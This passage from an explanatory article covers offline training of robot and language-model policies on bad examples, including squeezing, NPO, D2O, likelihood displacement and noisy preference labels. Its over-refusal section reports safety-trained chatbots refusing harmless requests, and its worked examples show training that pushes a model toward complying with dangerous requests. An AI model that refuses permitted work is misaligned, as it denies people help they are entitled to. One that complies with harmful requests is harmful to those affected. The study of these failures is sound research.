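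The values come from implicit Q-learning, which avoids estimating the values of untried actions. It sets a state's value V somewhat above the average value of the actions recorded there, by giving a weight of 0.7 to errors where an action's value exceeds V and 0.3 to the others. If the successful robots near a wall all turned away, and turning away has a value of 10, V is 10. Adding an equal number of collision recordings, in which robots drive on with a value of −10, lowers V to 4. Earlier actions that bring the robot close to the wall then have lower values, so the policy copies them less and keeps the robot farther from the wall.

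Wang and colleagues report that this reduced collisions without lowering the success rate, in simulation and on real robots. Simply mixing the two kinds of data raised the overall collision rate of implicit Q-learning from 12.3 to 14.8 per cent, although the difference is within the variation they report. A likely reason is that the mixed version also clones the collision steps, with weights that are always positive.

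Even with the two roles separated, the policy never trains on an action in a state that appears only in the collision data. The value networks can help the robot avoid such a state, but the robot does not learn from them how to recover once it gets there. The company could use its crash recordings for the same purpose if it also had rewards for ordinary driving.

*DevGRU* (2026) describes a way to supply the missing recovery actions. The researchers started with a navigation policy trained only on collision-free data and reproduced collisions that it caused, such as a robot heading for a wall after errors had accumulated in the position guiding it. For each collision, they computed a path that avoided it without sharp turns. This produced about 10,000 samples, which show what to do in states that the policy reaches through its own errors. Ordinary demonstrations rarely contain these states.

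Dataset Aggregation (DAgger) gets such corrections by running the current policy, asking an expert what to do in the states it reaches, adding the answers to the data and training again. The driving company could do something similar by putting a safety driver in each car and recording every intervention. This would help with unrecorded states and untried actions, but training would no longer be offline, and the company would need good examples from experts, which it had wanted to do without.

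The corrections help with unlabelled offences only if the safety driver recognises the offence and intervenes. The company can also look for them in the recordings before any car goes on the road. A reviewer who watches 100 randomly chosen recordings has an over 99 per cent chance of seeing an offence that occurs in 5 per cent of all recordings, and a 63 per cent chance of seeing one that occurs in 1 per cent.

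## Language models trained offline on bad responses

Chatbot companies also collect recordings of bad behaviour, because users flag toxic and dangerous replies. A *language model*, the system behind a chatbot, writes a reply one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training it to avoid stored bad replies can fail in the same three ways as training the car, but the causes are only partly the same.

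### Replies as trajectories

The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, the action is the next token, and a complete reply is a trajectory. The label usually covers the whole reply, as it covers a whole journey in the control tasks. Unlike in driving, the next state is always known, because choosing a token just adds it to the text.

The comparison fails where the control methods rely on counting. Estimating a density ratio requires state-action pairs that recur or at least have close neighbours. Meta's Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token replies, so almost every stored text is unique beyond the first few words. Training on one reply affects others only through generalisation.

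Language models also have the advantage of having learned from a huge amount of text to write fluent and mostly useful replies before anyone trains them to avoid bad ones. This initial model, called the *reference model* π_ref, serves the same purpose as the unlabelled recordings, because its replies are a mix of good and bad. Engineers can sample new replies from it without endangering anyone. Many experiments on learning from bad replies do this during training, so they are not strictly offline.

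### Lowering the probability of one token

The model computes a score zᵢ for each token i and turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, π(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). To make a bad token b less likely, a training step of size η moves the scores against the gradient of log π(b). The changes are

- −η · (1 − π(b)) for the bad token,
- +η · π(j) for every other token j.

The tokens that were already likely therefore get the largest increase.

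Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and the model can begin its reply with "Sure", "Sorry" or an insult. The company repeatedly trains the model on a stored reply that begins with the insult, using η = 1. The numbers are invented.

| Training steps | "Sure" | "Sorry" | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| 1 | 81% | 18% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.001% |

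The first step lowers the probability of the insult by 4 percentage points and that of "Sorry" by 7, although nobody labelled "Sorry" as bad. After five steps, the model almost always complies with the dangerous request. Deleting the insult and rescaling the remaining probabilities would have left "Sure" at 74 per cent and "Sorry" at 26 per cent.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it gets worse as the penalised output becomes less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduced it in a plain softmax classifier with no language model, so it is not specific to text. A driving policy that used a softmax to pick from a list of actions would show the same effect if training lowered the probability of recorded actions. Weighted cloning avoids the problem because its weights are never negative.

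Penalising a likely token has the opposite effect. In the same example, one step against "Sure" gives 58 per cent for "Sure", 36 for "Sorry" and 6 for the insult. *BAPO* (2025) proves that, in general, penalising likely tokens flattens the distribution and penalising unlikely ones sharpens it. Stored replies are therefore riskier than fresh ones, because a model that trains on its own new replies rarely sees a bad one after it has learned to avoid it, whereas a stored bad reply stays in the data and training keeps penalising it.

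### Training on bad replies alone

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues for training on bad examples only. It cites a result in which penalising wrong answers, without rewarding right ones, matched a standard reinforcement-learning method. It argues that the model already assigns high probability to plausible answers, so the probability taken from wrong answers moves to right ones. But as the token example shows, the probability moves to whatever was already likely, which helps with an arithmetic problem the model can nearly solve and does harm when the most likely alternative is "Sure". The cited result also comes from training on answers generated during training, rather than offline.

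The simplest offline method, *gradient ascent*, lowers the log-probability of every stored bad reply. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested it on *unlearning*, making a model forget part of its training data. The benchmark has 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions about each, and the task is to forget 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors. Gradient ascent briefly improved forgetting, but then the model's general ability fell to zero and it wrote gibberish. When the task was to forget 1 per cent, the best result came at the sixth training step. Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that an engineer could use to decide when to stop.

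The cause is the one behind the runaway objectives in the control tasks: a log-probability has no lower limit. The push does not fade either, since the change to the bad token's score approaches η as its probability approaches zero. Zhang and colleagues replace the objective with *negative preference optimisation* (NPO), which minimises

(2/β) · E_bad[log(1 + (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^β)],

where x is the prompt, y is the bad reply and β is a positive setting. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

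W = 2 · π^β / (π^β + π_ref^β),

which is 1 at the start and shrinks as the reply becomes less likely. If every token in a 50-token reply has become half as probable and β is 0.1, W is 0.06.

NPO still has no target at which it stops. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple classification model, its parameters drift from their starting values in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, while under gradient ascent they drift in proportion to the number of steps. On the hardest of the three tasks, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors forgot enough and kept most of the model's ability. Up to a point, the added training also improved the forgetting. Unlearning is also easier to judge than avoidance, because the right result is known to be a model trained without the forgotten authors.

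Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, used bad replies to make a chatbot safer. They trained Alpaca, an early chatbot with 7 billion parameters, on about 14,000 prompts from a public safety data set. Their method, D2O, contrasts each human-labelled bad reply with eleven that the model generated. Other models scored the trained models' replies for harmfulness and helpfulness, and GPT-4 judged how often each trained model beat the original.

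| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Wins against Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Alpaca) | 1.36 | −11.86 | |
| Gradient ascent on bad replies | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20% |
| Bounded loss on bad replies | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34% |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32% |
| DPO on bad and self-generated replies | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52% |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 62% |
| D2O without moral instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 22% |

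The bounded loss has the same form as NPO, and DPO is a method for pairs of good and bad replies. Duan and colleagues write that gradient ascent led to catastrophic unlearning, but by their figures the model barely changed. It scored 38.63 on a general knowledge test, compared with 38.61 for Alpaca. The collapse that Zhang and colleagues saw is much better documented.

D2O worked almost as well when the model generated all its replies before training, with a harmfulness of −4.21, so it suits offline use. It is less clear that D2O learns from bad replies alone. The moral instructions in the last row are extra prompts that steered the self-generated replies towards harmless ones, and nearly all the improvement disappeared without them. The human labels mark only bad replies, but the model learned what to do instead from good examples generated with these instructions.

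Staying near the reference model is another way to limit the push. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, maximise

−E_bad[log π(y|x)] − k · KL(π_ref‖π),

where k sets the strength of the pull towards π_ref. For a single prompt, this is the same as maximising Σ (k · π_ref(y) − d_bad(y)) · log π(y), with d_bad now the distribution of bad replies. If every bracket is positive, the solution is proportional to k · π_ref − d_bad. That is the subtraction used in SafeDICE, with the reference model as the mixture and k = 1/α. In this case the language-model method and the control method share their mathematics.

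The formula also shows how strong the pull has to be. The brackets add up to k − 1, so if k is 1 or less, the bracket for at least one reply is negative unless the bad replies are distributed exactly like the reference model's. Training can then improve the objective indefinitely by making that reply less likely. In experiments, Abdolmaleki and colleagues found that learning from bad examples alone needed k above 1. They labelled half of the samples bad and used k = 2, which is the value the formula gives for that proportion.

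Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested their method on a language model by training Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on 500,000 prompts with four fresh replies to each. Learning from only the two worse replies worked, but learning from all four was faster. Their offline test used a robot that stacks objects. Cloning all 140,000 recorded episodes earned a reward of 24, and giving extra weight to good steps from 40,000 of them raised it only to 26. Pushing away from the bad steps instead raised it to 77, and doing both raised it to 93. The researchers acknowledge that they built the data set to make this effect strong. The labels came from a value function trained on rewards and covered single steps, so they guided the robot far more precisely than a few bad trajectories would.

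### When the preferred reply loses probability too

Most offline training on replies uses pairs of them. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) takes a preferred reply y⁺ and a dispreferred one y⁻, and increases the gap between log π(y⁺) − log π_ref(y⁺) and log π(y⁻) − log π_ref(y⁻). The loss depends only on this gap, so it can fall while both replies become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this *likelihood displacement*.

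Squeezing alone does not explain why the preferred token can lose probability. If the scores in the token example could move separately, a DPO step would raise the preferred token's score, lower the other's and leave the rest unchanged, so the preferred token would always gain probability. In a real model, the scores depend on each other. The model summarises the text so far in a list of numbers h, and each token z's score is the dot product of h and the token's own list, W_z. A DPO step moves h in the direction W₊ − W₋, the preferred token's list minus the other's, so every token's score changes according to how well its list lines up with that direction.

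In a simplified case with one number per token, "Yes" is at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves h by −1 − (−2) = +1, towards "Yes". If "No" starts at 85 per cent, "Yes" at 10 and "Never" at 5, raising h by 1 changes them to 53, 46 and 1. The model now prefers "No" to "Never" more strongly, but "Yes" has gained all the probability that the other two lost.

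Razin and colleagues found the same pattern in real models trained on one prompt at a time with one-token answers. Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, while the probability of "Yes" rose. They then trained two chatbots to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two replies to every prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as preferred. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both replies were refusals, so training pushed the model away from one refusal and towards a very similar one. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent.

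This is overcorrection, and it made the models less safe. In the control tasks, good steps lost weight because a classifier could not distinguish them from bad ones. Here, the labels may be right, but the good reply still loses probability because the network represents the good and bad replies similarly.

Razin and colleagues prevented the fall in refusal rates by filtering out pairs with similar replies. They scored similarity using the model's internal representations and kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the least similar replies. Adding a term that directly raises the probability of preferred replies also prevented the fall, but filtering raised refusals more. *ECHO* (2026) found in experiments that such a term did not stop preference training from building up a shared shift in the model's internal state until the text collapsed.

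Filtering out similar pairs can remove the most instructive examples. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding that models learn substantially more from near-miss answers than from random wrong ones. Near misses are also common, making up 35 per cent of the stored wrong answers used in training in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026). Most of the reasoning in such an answer is worth keeping, but the label marks the whole answer as wrong.

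### Stored replies with negative rewards

Policy-gradient methods train on a numerical reward for each reply instead of on pairs of replies. The simplest, REINFORCE, weights the gradient of log π(y|x) by the reply's reward minus a *baseline*, often the average reward for that prompt, so replies with rewards below the baseline get a negative weight. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems and found that accuracy fell substantially as the training answers came from older and older versions of the model.

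*Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a vicious cycle in which the gradient from a wrong answer grows as the answer becomes less likely. This growth is limited when the gradient is measured on the token scores. For the insult in the earlier example, the gradient on its own score rises only from 0.95 to 1. The harm occurs because the gradient never shrinks, however unlikely the answer becomes.

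A method called AsymRE, from Arnal and colleagues in 2025, lowers the baseline b by an extra amount δ. The objective for the stored replies, each with reward R, then splits into two parts:

Σ (R − b + δ) · log π = Σ (R − b) · log π + δ · Σ log π.

The second part is behavioural cloning of everything in the data. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets it as a pull that keeps the model within what the stored replies cover. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline of 0.5, right and wrong answers have weights of 0.5 and −0.5. Setting δ to 0.3 changes them to 0.8 and −0.2, and at 0.5 the model clones only the right answers. The push weight λ makes the same trade-off in the control tasks, and in both cases a stronger pull towards the data also makes the model copy more of the bad data.

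The gain in practice looks modest. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) compared AsymRE with GRPO, a common method that scores each answer against others to the same question. AsymRE averaged 48.4 per cent across seven mathematics benchmarks and GRPO averaged 46.4, but AsymRE did worse on three of the seven. This was a milder test than fully offline training, because the answers were somewhat out of date rather than fixed in advance.

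### Refusing harmless requests

A chatbot that refuses everything never gives a dangerous answer, so researchers also measure *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. The safe prompts in XSTest, a common benchmark, resemble unsafe requests. The benchmark has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones, according to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026). A model that always refuses scores perfectly on the unsafe prompts and fails all 250 safe ones. The refusal rate on unsafe prompts indicates how much safety a model gains by refusing, and the rate on safe prompts shows how much helpfulness it loses. Harm has to be judged separately, because a reply that doesn't refuse may still be harmless.

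*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to the harmless parts of harmful prompts. For example, a prompt seeking help stealing documents from an office also includes a mention of filing cabinets and a request for steps, which are harmless. After safety training, models refused many requests that contained only such harmless parts, including one about retrieving documents legally. They refused less often as the researchers reworded these requests to be less like the harmful originals.

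This over-refusal has the same cause as the town-centre example, where a classifier marked ordinary driving as bad because it appeared only in bad journeys. But the language models learned by imitating refusals, and nothing pushed them away from bad replies, so their over-refusal isn't evidence of the runaway push in gradient ascent. Similarly, in the unlearning experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to answer "I don't know" to questions about authors they were meant to forget also tended to give that answer to common-sense questions.

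The helpfulness score in Duan and colleagues' table is the closest measurement of overcorrection from training on bad replies alone. D2O scored 1.3 points lower than Alpaca, while DPO trained on the same replies lost almost no helpfulness but was less safe than D2O. The score does not show how much of D2O's loss came from harmless requests, so some of it may have come from properly declining harmful ones.

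### Harmful requests that the data do not contain

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes a coverage gap in offline preference training. The model learns only from comparisons already collected, so mistakes that arise in its own text may remain. Suppose a model answers a dangerous request with "Sure" 70 per cent of the time, "Certainly" 20 per cent and "Sorry" 10 per cent, and the stored bad reply begins with "Sure". If the score for each opening can change independently, one training step against that reply raises "Certainly" by 8 percentage points and "Sorry" by less than 3. The model has mostly shifted to another way of complying, and no stored reply begins with "Certainly" to correct what follows.

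Generalisation can help here, because a real model represents "Sure" and "Certainly" similarly, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower that of the other. This similarity puts good replies at risk in DPO, but it also spreads avoidance to bad replies that are missing from the training data. How far the avoidance spreads has to be measured. In *From Threat to Tool* (2025), some safety-trained models gave harmful replies to under 1 per cent of prompts like those in training, but did much worse on two other benchmarks.

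The missing requests are like the driving company's unlabelled offences, because no label distinguishes them from acceptable behaviour. The model's drift into its own unfamiliar text corresponds to distributional shift. The parallel with untried actions is weaker, because DPO and NPO have no separate value network that could overestimate the value of such actions.

### Mislabelled pairs

In preference data, the mixed-quality problem is that some pairs are labelled the wrong way round. A flipped pair does more direct damage than a bad driver hidden in unlabelled data, because it pushes the model both towards the bad reply and away from the good one. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) flipped 0, 20 and 40 per cent of labels at random in one data set of chatbot dialogues and one of summaries. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each trained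 model won against the model it started from. Dr.DPO is a variant of DPO designed to resist noise.

| Test | DPO | Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|
| First model, dialogues | 85.4 / 80.4 / 69.8 | 88.2 / 88.2 / 81.6 |
| First model, summaries | 72.2 / 64.6 / 56.1 | 86.8 / 84.3 / 82.9 |
| Second model, dialogues | 75.4 / 68.2 / 58.2 | 80.2 / 77.7 / 68.2 |
| Second model, summaries | 73.9 / 65.4 / 54.5 | 82.9 / 80.1 / 70.5 |

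DPO got worse in every case but still won more than half of its comparisons when 40 per cent of the labels were wrong. Random flips partly cancel out, since 60 right labels outweigh 40 wrong ones on average. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30 per cent of the labels in the safety data set that Duan and colleagues used, and similarly found plain DPO highly sensitive to the flips.

*Robust DPO* corrects for the flips by subtraction. If each label is wrong with probability ε, and L(m) is the DPO loss for a pair with gap m, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss as

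((1 − ε) · L(m) − ε · L(−m)) / (1 − 2ε).

Robust DPO uses the same idea as SafeDICE's subtraction, but the engineer must supply ε, just as DWBC's user must guess α. The subtraction also brings back the incentive to keep widening the gap without limit. Plain DPO's loss levels off at zero as the gap grows, but robust DPO subtracts a multiple of L(−m), which grows without limit. At ε = 0.2, once a pair's gap is large, each further unit of gap still lowers the corrected loss by about a third of a unit. This follows from the formula, and may be one reason why robust DPO still did worse at the higher flip rates in the *CompassDPO* tests.

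Identifying individual flipped pairs is harder than allowing for them on average. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), at most half of the pairs that the method flagged were actually flipped, so it reduced their weight instead of reversing them. *TLRS-DPO* (2026) limits the damage from wrong labels by penalising only the tokens it scores as risky. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, its win rate fell by 2.9 per cent, compared with 8.7 per cent for DPO.

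Randomly flipped labels probably do less harm than real labelling mistakes. People are most likely to mislabel a pair when the two replies are almost equally good, and those replies are often similar. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links such ambiguous pairs to likelihood displacement, so the pairs with the least reliable labels may also be the ones that most damage the model's good behaviour.
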